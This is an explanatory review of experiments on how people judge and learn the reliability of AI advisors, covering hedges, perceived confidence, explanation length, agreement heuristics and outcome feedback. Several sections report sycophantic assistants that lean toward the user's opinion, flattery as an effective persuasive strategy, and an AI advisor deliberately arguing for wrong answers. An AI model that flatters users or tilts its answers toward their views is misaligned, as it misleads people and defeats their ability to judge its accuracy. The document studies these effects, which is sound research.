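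In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges on people who could see the whole answer. In 2023 they asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of the participants help from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly. In one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedge was impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more or less likely to be right.

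| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges improved accuracy by 9 points, although they carried no information about whether the AI was right. They helped because this AI was no more accurate than a coin flip, so anything that made people doubt it was useful. In the group with first-person hedges, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions where the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% where the AI was right. If those rates held for other assistants, random hedging would begin to do harm once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Most current assistants are well above that on ordinary questions, so they need to hedge mainly where they are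 likely to be wrong.

The group without an AI did best because people in it used an internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never hedged. Having an answer in front of them made people less likely to check. They checked somewhat more when the AI hedged, especially when the hedge was in the first person.

Some participants didn't take the AI's hedges as a sign of doubt. When asked why it expressed uncertainty, a few said it was protecting itself from liability or trying to seem more human. Users who read every hedge as a legal disclaimer have good reason to ignore it, so an assistant that hedges everything teaches its users to ignore its hedges.

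People also perceive confidence where the assistant has expressed none. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. Participants watched another agent make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and rated how confident it seemed, though it never stated its confidence. The agent was described as either a person or a machine, but the same formulas generated the accuracy and response times of both. Participants consistently rated the machine as more confident.

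The effect also appeared with a general-knowledge quiz, but it was smaller for recognising emotions, which people presumably expect machines to be worse at. In the last experiment, the researchers manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' ability, and the confidence ratings changed accordingly. So part of the confidence a user perceives in an AI's answer comes from her own opinion of AI. If she then treats that confidence as evidence that the answer is right, she counts her opinion twice.

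Research reviewed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people are also more likely to request advice from an advisor who seems confident. Someone choosing between several assistants without seeing outcomes may therefore come to favor the most overconfident one.

### Length and polish

Users who can't read an assistant's confidence from its words may still be able to judge its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to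 its answer, which ordinary users don't see.

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The size of this error is hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, and participants may have been thinking of the models' usual performance.

The gap in discrimination is more telling because it compares people and models on the same questions. The AUROC was 0.746 to 0.781 for the models' internal confidence but only 0.589 to 0.602 for participants' estimates, even though participants had read a full explanation of every answer. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached participants.

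In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and their opening words ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). People's estimates followed the opening words closely. They also rose with length. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the briefest versions gave only the answer and its level of certainty, in about nine words. People were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the briefest versions. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read more: the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. (Both numbers are low partly because the opening words had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.)

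A user who finds a long answer more convincing than a short one should ask whether the extra text contains anything she can check. If it doesn't, she should be no more confident than she would be in the short answer. This is hard to do outside one's own field, where people need advice most.

Participants had little to go on when they overrode the models. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were right on around 50% of all the questions, so participants did have some sense of when an answer was doubtful, but their own answers were no better. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the opening words happened to match the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination both improved,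 but participants' own answers did not.

The evidence is weaker for polish than for length. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), people rated AI-written text as clearer and slightly more engaging than human-written text, but saw little difference in competence or trustworthiness. Good prose may make an answer easier to accept without making its source seem more expert.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

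A user who knows something about the subject can also use her own opinion as evidence. If she is sure of an answer and the assistant disagrees, the assistant is probably wrong. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) tested whether people judge advisors this way. The advisors were recorded human voices, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI.

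In the first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and said which had more dots and how sure they were. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. One of four advisors then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one was always right when she said "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether she was right. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

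Participants trusted and followed the more accurate and better-calibrated advisors more, and the tone made no significant difference. In the group without the tone, the effects on how far people followed the advice were significant, but the effects on trust ratings just missed significance. So people can learn something about an advisor without seeing outcomes.

The reason is that agreement depends on accuracy. On a two-option question, if the user is right with probability a, the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent:

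agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

For a user who is right 70% of the time, an 80% advisor will agree on 62% of questions and a 60% advisor on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, but a 20-point difference in accuracy has shrunk to 8 points. If the user takes the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy, she will underrate them both, and she can never find out that an advisor is better than she is. She can solve the equation for b instead:

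b = (agreement rate + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

With 62% agreement, this gives the correct accuracy for the advisor, 80%. But it also magnifies any error in the agreement rate. If she is right 70% of the time, a 5-point error in the agreement rate becomes a 12.5-point error in her estimate of the advisor's accuracy.

A better method is to count agreement mainly on questions where she is sure. If she is right on 95% of those, the 80% advisor will agree with her on 77% of them and the 60% advisor on 59%, so the agreement rate is close to each advisor's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, and a model that used it predicted participants' final confidence better than one that counted all agreement equally. But when the advisor is an AI assistant, the heuristic measures its accuracy on the questions where she didn't need it, which may be a poor guide to its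 accuracy on the hard ones.

The larger problem is that an advisor's judgments may not be independent of the user's. In their second experiment, with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisors' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with the participant. One advisor was accurate but often disagreed, mostly when the participant was wrong. Another was inaccurate but often agreed, slightly more so when the participant was wrong than when she was right. The table shows how informative each advisor's opinion was to a participant who began with a 70% chance of being right.

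| Advisor | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Chance the participant is right after agreement | Chance after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeable | 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, agreeable | 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

Without feedback, participants' trust ratings rose with an advisor's agreement rate and showed no effect of accuracy, even though agreement from the inaccurate, agreeable advisor should have made them slightly less confident. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings most, though agreement still raised them somewhat. Even without feedback, however, the accurate advisors moved participants' answers somewhat more than the inaccurate ones did, though agreement had the stronger effect.

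In the third experiment, three advisors had the same accuracy (70%) and agreement rate (58%). They differed only in when they agreed with participants who were right. The "bias-sharing" advisor agreed more when the participant was confident, the "anti-bias" advisor agreed more when the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often. An unsure person gains more from support than a confident one, so the anti-bias advisor was the most informative.

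Participants who got feedback trusted the anti-bias advisor most and the bias-sharing advisor least. Those without feedback trusted the bias-sharing advisor most, significantly more than the neutral advisor, though the difference from the anti-bias advisor was not quite significant. Nothing in the task gave the advisors a reason to flatter participants. The preference came entirely from participants judging the advice by their own confident opinions.

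The method also fails when agreement can't reveal an assistant's errors. Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. The first four conversations covered two questions the student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. A "helpful" advisor argued for the correct answer every time, and an "unhelpful" one argued for the wrong answer every time.

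This design prevents students from using agreement to tell the advisors apart. The helpful advisor supported the student's two right answers and opposed the two wrong ones, and the unhelpful advisor did the reverse, so each agreed with two of her confident opinions and disagreed with two others. Students could identify the unhelpful advisor only by the quality of its arguments, and they didn't. Across the experiments, students without feedback sided with the unhelpful advisor 48% of the time and with the helpful one 38%. When they learned the correct answers, the figures were 21% and 67%. Jones and colleagues had predicted that students would notice indirect signs, such as an advisor contradicting itself, but the students did not.

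### Assistants that lean toward the user

Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the student was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success. Similarly, participants in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment rated more sycophantic advisors, both human and AI, as less manipulative. So sycophancy doesn't put users on their guard. Donations, however, were about the same whether participants had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

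An assistant that leans toward the user's opinion makes the agreement method even less reliable than an advisor who merely shares some of her biases does. The leaning assistant described earlier agrees with 95% of the user's right answers and 70% of her wrong ones. If she is again right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, the assistant is right on 69% of them and agrees with her on 85%. An independent assistant with the same accuracy would agree with her on only 54%.

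Suppose this user reasons perfectly by the rules of probability but doesn't know that the assistant leans. What she concludes depends on what she assumes about it:

| What the user assumes | Her chance of being right after agreement | Her chance after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| It is independent and 85% accurate (its agreement rate) | 89% | 21% |
| It is independent and 69% accurate (its true accuracy) | 77% | 40% |
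| It leans as described (the truth) | 67% | 20% |

The user who treats the assistant's agreement rate as its accuracy happens to have almost exactly the right confidence after it disagrees with her. After it agrees, which happens 85% of the time, she is 22 percentage points too confident. If she learns the assistant's true accuracy, for example from a benchmark, that error falls to 10 points, but she then gives disagreement too little weight. To interpret both agreement and disagreement correctly, she needs to know how often the assistant agrees with her when she is right and how often it agrees when she is wrong.

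Asking again can make a user more overconfident. If the first user in the table treats a second agreement as new evidence, her confidence rises from 89% to 98%. If the assistant is only repeating itself, though, her real chance of being right is still 67%. Her logic is sound, but she is wrong about where the agreement comes from.

It would help if users kept their opinions to themselves, but they reveal them without noticing. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, a 2026 review, points out that people come to chatbots with existing beliefs and ask leading questions. Asking "Why is my landlord wrong about the deposit?" reveals the user's view as clearly as stating it would.

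One way a user can check whether an assistant leans toward her views, without seeing outcomes, is to compare how often it agrees with her to how often she thinks she is right. On two-option questions, even a perfect assistant that answers independently can't agree with her more often than she is right. If she thinks she gets about 60% of such questions right and the assistant agrees with her 85% of the time, she can conclude that it leans toward her or shares her mistakes, unless she has badly underestimated her own accuracy.

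The other check is to ask the same question in two new conversations, giving opposite opinions. The assistant in the example is right 95% of the time when she states the right opinion and 30% of the time when she states the wrong one, so its answer must change with hers on at least 65 questions out of 100. If it never contradicts her in both conversations, its answer stays the same on the other 35 questions, and 30 of those answers are right. An answer that stays the same is therefore right 86% of the time. When the answer changes, she learns nothing from it and has only her own judgment, which is right 60% of the time.

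If she follows the steady answers and uses her own judgement for the rest, she gets 69 out of 100 right, the same as if she had stated her opinion and accepted whatever the assistant said. But she now knows which 35 answers she can rely on and which 65 she should look up.

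## Learning an assistant's bias from outcomes

A user who looks up an assistant's doubtful answers will remember some of the results, and the next time it is "80% sure" she will have a sense of how likely it is to be right. Several experiments measure how accurate this sense becomes when people get outcome feedback, meaning that they learn after each decision whether the advice was right. Feedback seems to be necessary, since participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), who got AI recommendations but no explicit feedback, showed no learning over time on average.

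### Fifty answers in nine minutes

Li and Steyvers ran the cleanest test, an experiment with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged the AI "Correct" or "Wrong", found out immediately whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was. The dots were a cover story, with equal numbers of each colour, so participants could learn only how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. They made 50 judgements in about nine minutes.

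Each person worked with one of four AIs. All four were right on half of their answers, so always believing the AI would score 50%, and so would never believing it. They differed in the confidence they stated:

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, judgements 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, judgements 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
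| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. They believed 62% of its wrong answers at first but 19% in the last ten judgements. They also believed 92% of its right answers, so they weren't doubting everything it said.

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. People started below chance because they assumed that high confidence was a good sign, and 44% of them never learned to use the AI well (their accuracy over the last 20 judgements was 60% or lower). With each of the other AIs, fewer than 15% failed. The people who failed with the reversed AI ended up treating all its confidence levels alike, rather than continuing to trust its high-confidence answers. They had noticed that the confidence scores were misleading but not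 that they were misleading in a consistent and therefore useful direction.

Jones and colleagues ran experiments in which an AI advisor argued for assigned answers. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, an advisor that was always wrong lost influence. In the first conversation, 56% of the students it disagreed with switched to its answer, compared with 35% in the fourth. But on a fifth question, which students were very unsure about, 61% adopted the advisor's answer. There were only two options, so the advisor's record of four wrong answers out of four was a reason to lean toward the other one. Whether that is the right lesson depends on why the advisor was wrong, and students couldn't tell. They rated "it made errors" and "it was instructed to mislead" as about equally likely.

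### How the learning works, step by step

Li and Steyvers explain their results with a simple model. It assumes that a participant turns the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived accuracy v using the log-odds formula from earlier, with baseline trust b and sensitivity to confidence w. After each answer she compares v with what happened, and adjusts:

error = outcome − v (the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong)

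new b = b + rate × error

new w = w + rate × error × log-odds(c)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning. The rates set how much she adjusts after one surprise. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for b and w after right and wrong AI answers. For the overconfident AI, the rate for b was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. The rate for w was 0.05 after a wrong answer and 0.55 after a right one.

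For example, a typical participant starts with b = 0.62 and w = 0.55 for this AI. The AI states 80%, which is 1.386 in log-odds.

1. Her perceived accuracy has log-odds of 0.62 + 0.55 × 1.386 = 1.38, so v is 80%. She happens to take the AI's confidence at face value.
2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the error is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80.
3. Baseline trust becomes 0.62 + 0.46 × (−0.80) = 0.25.
4. Sensitivity becomes 0.55 + 0.05 × (−0.80) × 1.386 = 0.49.

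The next time the AI states 80% confidence, she gives it a 72% chance of being right. Most of the change is in b, so the mistake also lowers her estimates at other confidence levels. For a stated 60%, her estimate drops from 70% to 61%. If the AI had been right, the error would have been 0.20, and her estimate for a stated 80% would have risen to 84%, mostly through a change in w.

The formula for w multiplies the error by the log-odds of the stated confidence, which are zero at 50%, so a mistake at 50% confidence can't change w. The overconfident AI's mistakes centred on 50%, so participants had to learn its sensitivity mainly from its right answers, which came with high confidence. The underconfident AI's right answers centred on 50%, so participants had to learn mainly from its mistakes, which came with low confidence. The estimated rates are also reversed between the two AIs.

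After 50 judgements, b had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI, and w had risen to about 2.8. The table compares the beliefs these values imply with the AI's real accuracy, calculated from the distributions that generated its confidence scores.

| Stated confidence | Believed accuracy at the start | Believed accuracy after 50 answers | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | 0% |
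| 60% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% | 100% |

A user starts believing the AI when she thinks it has more than a 50% chance of being right, which happens when the log-odds of its stated confidence exceed −b/w. At the start, this cutoff was −0.62/0.55 = −1.13, or a stated confidence of about 0.25. By the end it was 1.9/2.8 = 0.68, or a stated confidence of about 0.66. Participants had moved most of the way to the ideal cutoff of 0.73. The remaining gap had little effect, since it only matters for answers labelled 70%, about one in sixteen.

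With the underconfident AI, the cutoff hardly moved. It began at about 0.26, because people were generous to every AI at first, and the ideal was 0.27. But w improved as participants' vague preference for confident answers became a fairly sharp cutoff, and their accuracy rose by 26 points.

The line was still less sharp than it should have been. The distributions behind the AI imply a w of 8, nearly three times what participants reached. The gap may come from inconsistent button presses rather than wrong beliefs. The model treats v as the probability of pressing "Correct", so someone who knows the cutoff perfectly but sometimes presses the wrong button appears to have a low w. Sticking strictly to a cutoff of 0.66 would have given 94% accuracy, but participants managed 87%, so inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than the misplaced cutoff did.

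### How much depends on the set-up

These results show that people can recalibrate, but they are weaker evidence about whether users of an ordinary assistant will, because almost everything about the experiment made learning easier.

Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so each participant saw about 25 errors. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would make that many errors in about 250 answers. The casual user described earlier, who learns five outcomes a week, would take almost a year to see them.

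The AI's confidence was also a very good guide to whether it was right. Its confidence had an AUROC above 0.99, compared with the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report for most models on factual questions, and an ideal observer could have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. If the AUROC had been in the middle of that range and the AI had still been right half the time, an ideal observer would have judged only about 71% of the answers correctly, so a beginner at 62% would have had little room to improve. Feedback would also have been more confusing, because even the best rule would have failed on nearly three answers in ten.

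The bias was also large. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by about 19 points on average, and answers given 60% confidence were almost never right. An assistant that is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence has a far subtler bias.

Participants also had no opinion of their own about the dots. Real users can often check an answer against what they know, but they also have to judge their own accuracy and may be attached to their opinions. Li and Steyvers name this as a limitation, along with the instant feedback and the single short session. The experiment does not show whether participants would have remembered the correction a week later or used it on a different kind of question.

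### Reported beliefs that stay where they are

A larger experiment, with people who did have opinions of their own, looks less encouraging. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI on ten rounds each of judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds. In every round, participants chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

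To decide how much people should have learned, Biswas and colleagues used a standard Bayesian rule:

belief = (n × starting belief + right answers) / (n + answers seen)

Here n is how many answers' worth of evidence the person's starting belief represents. Before each task, the researchers asked each participant what she would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong, and inferred n from her replies. Someone who starts at 70% and would drop to 64% after one wrong answer has an n of about 10.

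Suppose that person moves to the grammar task, where the AI's real accuracy was 30%. After she sees it get three of ten answers right, the rule lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 70% to (7 + 3) / 20 = 50%. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction but, on average, about half as far as under the rule (the estimated slope was 0.52), which would leave her at about 60%.

Very few participants actually learned at half speed. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback, and another 9% changed by less than five points. The slope was 0.49 across all rounds, but 0.95, close to the full Bayesian step, in the rounds where the report changed.

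A pooled slope of one half can come from everybody moving half as far as they should, or from a mixture of people who don't move and people who move the full distance. These call for different remedies. The pooled slope is higher than the roughly 0.3 one might expect from a slope of 0.95 in about a third of the rounds, because reports moved mostly after surprising outcomes. The Bayesian step is large after such outcomes, and large steps count for more in a regression.

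However, the 0.95 doesn't show that people who change their reports are good Bayesians. Someone whose real opinion of the AI falls by two points a round, but who reports only multiples of ten, would report no change for four rounds and then a drop of ten points. Judged only on the round in which she moved, she would seem to have overreacted fivefold, though she learned steadily. Leaving out the rounds without movement removes the evidence of slowness and keeps the jumps. The reanalysis therefore treats the figure as a description of the data, not as a measure of how people learn.

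A participant may leave her report unchanged for several reasons. She may not have changed her mind, she may have changed it by less than she thought worth reporting, or she may round. She may also have stopped bothering after answering the same question 30 times. The pattern over time fits this last explanation slightly, since 37% of reports changed in the first rounds of a task and about 30% later, but a sensible learner also changes her reports less as evidence accumulates.

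Some participants never changed their reports in any of the 30 rounds. They began and finished each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while the other participants' error fell from 31 points to 21. Both groups had seen equally surprising outcomes. A habit of reporting in multiples of ten can't explain an error of 30 points, so the first group had either learned nothing or had no interest in reporting what they had learned.

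None of the measured traits predicted which reports would stay flat, including AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking, and a general tendency to trust machines. Often the same person's reports stayed flat in one task but not in another. Reports were more likely to change the further the outcome was from the person's belief. The odds of a change were nearly four times as high after an outcome the person had thought impossible as after one they had thought certain.

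The contrast with Li and Steyvers is smaller than it looks. They never asked participants to state their beliefs, but used a model to infer them from choices with money at stake in each. Their participants also had 50 rounds on one task, while these participants had ten on each of three. Their participants were learning which confidence labels to believe, while those in the larger experiment were estimating a single overall accuracy. People may well learn to act on a pattern before they revise their stated estimates. Settling this would take an experiment that records both choices and stated beliefs over many rounds and pays people for the accuracy of their beliefs.

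Stated beliefs do matter for behaviour, though. In the original analysis, when a participant's belief in the AI rose by ten points and her confidence in herself stayed the same, her odds of letting it answer rose by about 21%.

People who suspect they aren't updating their estimate of an assistant's bias can apply the Bayesian rule by hand. Suppose a user guesses that her assistant is right 85% of the time when it says it is 90% confident, and she gives that guess the weight of ten observed answers. If 14 of the next 20 answers given at 90% confidence are right, her new estimate is (8.5 + 14) / 30 = 75%. The rule changes the estimate slightly after every outcome, including the unsurprising ones that people tend to ignore.

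### Experience with one task spills into the next

Participants in the three-task experiment also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their belief in the AI was at the end of a task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. So a user who finishes the picture questions with 85% belief in the AI starts the grammar task about 12 points higher than one who finishes travel planning at 45%.

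Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error because, in their view, a rational user would start fresh with each task. That seems too strict, since how well an AI system does at one task is some evidence of how well it does at another, particularly for a user who knows nothing else about it. In this experiment the evidence was misleading because the AI was designed to be worst at grammar and best at pictures. Carry-over is a problem mainly when learning is slow. A wrong starting point matters little to someone who learns quickly, but ten rounds were too few to correct it here.

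General attitudes also shift people's initial beliefs. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with an initial belief roughly eight points higher. People with higher AI literacy scores also started out more optimistic, even though the AI then got most of the grammar questions wrong.

### After a run of confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) studied what happens when an AI becomes unreliable for a while and then recovers. Participants each saw 60 invented trivia questions with an AI's answer and its confidence. For each question, they judged whether the AI was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They then saw the outcome and won or lost their stake.

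In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Other participants saw ten answers like these, then several wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then answers like the first ten until the end.

| Confident mistakes in a row | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements right, up to question 40 | Judgements right, after question 40 | Earned from question 19 on |
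|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

By the last 20 questions, participants who had seen the AI make five mistakes had recovered almost all of their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, compared with the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less per question. Someone who is right 90% of the time and wins or loses the amount they bet should bet the full 10 cents. Over these questions, the participants earned about 1.5 cents less per question than the control group. About 1.2 cents of that gap came from smaller bets, and the rest came from worse judgement.

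Some caution was sensible at question 16, because five confident mistakes in a row are good evidence that something is wrong with the AI, and participants couldn't know that it wouldn't happen again. Caution was harder to justify after 25 or more normal answers, in which the AI was never wrong at a stated confidence above 55%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these normal answers calibrated, but they were underconfident, since the AI stated 57% confidence on average and was right 70% of the time. Participants therefore had good reason to trust its high-confidence answers more than the label "calibrated" suggests.

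Underconfidence also lowered participants' earnings. In another group, the AI's five unusual answers were right but came with only 10% to 40% confidence. These participants later earned 4.2 cents a question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 in the group that saw confident mistakes.

Confident mistakes in one subject also lowered users' bets in another. When the questions mixed trivia and mathematics and only one subject had confident mistakes, bets fell by 0.9 cents in that subject and by 0.5 cents in the other. The users' caution was partly right, since they distinguished between the two, but their bets fell over half as much in the subject without those mistakes.

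These results come from a session of about seven minutes with a simulated AI. As Dhuliawala and colleagues point out, real users come and go, and their distrust might fade between visits. It might equally lead them to stop using the assistant, in which case they would never see that it had improved.

### Outcomes that arrive late, or mixed together

Every experiment so far gave participants an outcome for each answer within seconds. Researchers have studied the messier conditions of ordinary use much less. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people deciding with help from an algorithm and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Most trials therefore can't show whether a tool helps from the first day, only after its users have learned its faults,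 or only until they stop paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring a "habituation effect", the difference in results on the same day between people who have had the tool all along and people who are getting it for the first time. To measure it, a trial has to introduce the tool to different people at different times.

Delayed outcomes do harm even when they are perfectly clear. If outcomes lag by 20 answers, a new user judges the first 20 without feedback, and in the dot experiment that would have been the period when she believed most of the overconfident AI's mistakes. By the time she learns an outcome, she may also have forgotten how sure the assistant was, unless she kept a log.

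The harder problem is that a delayed outcome usually reflects several decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with 26 people who played six rounds of a naval strategy game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI advised them on defence and another on attack. Players could see a running score, but it reflected all their decisions so far, and nothing showed which piece of advice had been bad.

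Neither AI gave the best advice, but the defence AI's mistake hurt scores more. It told players to send out defenders immediately and together, while players who waited and sent them out gradually scored better. The timing of the attack mattered much less. Yet after a bad game, many players kept their approach to defence and switched from attacking early to attacking late. After a good game, they mostly kept the same attack timing.

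Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong advisor. That is plausible but not certain, because the evidence shows what players changed but not why. A player who believed she lost because of weak defence might reasonably have held back her attackers as a reserve, even though it didn't work. The sample is also small. Either way, players changed a minor cause of their losses and left the main one in place.

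Users of general assistants face the same problem when an answer depends on several steps. If a market report turns out to be wrong, the fault may lie in the search results, in the assistant's summary of them, or in the user's question. If she blames "the assistant" for all three, she learns a bias that none of them has. She can avoid this by checking an intermediate step as well as the final outcome. For example, comparing one of the report's figures with its source gives her evidence about the summary that she couldn't get from the success or failure of a product launch based on the report.

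### Outcomes that appear only when the user follows the advice

In many decisions, the user sees an outcome only if she acts. A manager, for example, learns how a candidate turns out only if she hires him. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) give this as a main reason why people's misjudgements of AI persist, along with AI's uneven performance across tasks and the speed at which models change. They argue this in support of a mathematical model but do not measure it. They take the mechanism from earlier theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, who call it verification bias.

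It distorts what the user learns. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are suitable. The manager judges 60% of applicants correctly and the assistant 75%, and their errors are independent. She hires only applicants they both favour.

- Of the people she hires, 82% turn out well. If she credits the assistant with this, she overrates it, because its recommendations alone are right 75% of the time.
- Of the people she turns down against the assistant's advice, 67% would have turned out well. These are 22.5% of all applicants, and she never finds out about any of them.

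So she concludes from experience that the assistant is excellent and that her veto does no harm. In fact, she overrates its accuracy and underuses its advice.

Users who follow an assistant too often will see its mistakes and can cut back, but users who follow it too rarely see nothing that would change their minds. Similarly, a user who ignores every answer labeled below 80% confidence can discover that the "90%" answers are right less than 90% of the time, but not that the "60%" answers are right more than 60% of the time. This suggests that people learning from unaided experience will correct for an assistant's overconfidence more reliably than for its underconfidence. The laboratory studies would miss this difference because they showed participants the outcome whether or not they had followed the AI.

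This problem doesn't arise when the user learns the right answer whether or not she follows the advice. If she overrides the assistant on whether a contract permits subletting, for example, she eventually finds out whether it was right. In other cases, she can follow a random sample of the advice she would otherwise reject and record what happens. This is practical for recipes and search terms but nearly useless for hiring, since by the formula used earlier a manager would need about 54 such hires to tell a 67% success rate from a coin flip.

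### Mistakes on questions that look easy

People judge each other's abilities partly by the difficulty of the problems they solve. A colleague who can solve a hard problem can presumably solve an easy one of the same kind, so people can learn a lot from seeing one success. AI systems don't follow this pattern, so a user who relies on it will draw the wrong conclusion from a correct outcome.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a successful diagram.

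Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. A participant who expected to do as well as the attempts she had watched should have been willing to pay up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids should be lower than that, because she had to write the description herself and might have disliked the risk. But even someone who expected 40% of her own descriptions to fail would have lowered her bid by 12 cents between one error and five, and the actual drop was 6. As in the three-task experiment, people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

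Bids did not differ reliably between tools that failed on easy diagrams (23 cents) and tools that failed on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because they make a tool look unpredictable. Both kinds of failure depended on the diagrams' complexity, so perhaps people easily saw the pattern and could predict when the tool would fail, even if failing on all the simple diagrams was odd.

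A user who has watched an assistant fail on simple diagrams ought to bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave her average bid unchanged. The comparison of average bids therefore doesn't show whether participants adjusted in this way. A user can make the adjustment deliberately by sorting outcomes according to where the assistant has failed before, instead of by what she finds hard. If it keeps miscounting items in short lists, she should check short lists, even if it has just handled a difficult contract well.

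## Applying a known bias to each new answer

A user who has learned that an assistant's "90%" means 75% still has to apply that correction to each new answer. Most participants in Li and Steyvers's study managed this with a single AI. People have done worse in harder conditions, which mostly involved human or fictional advisors.

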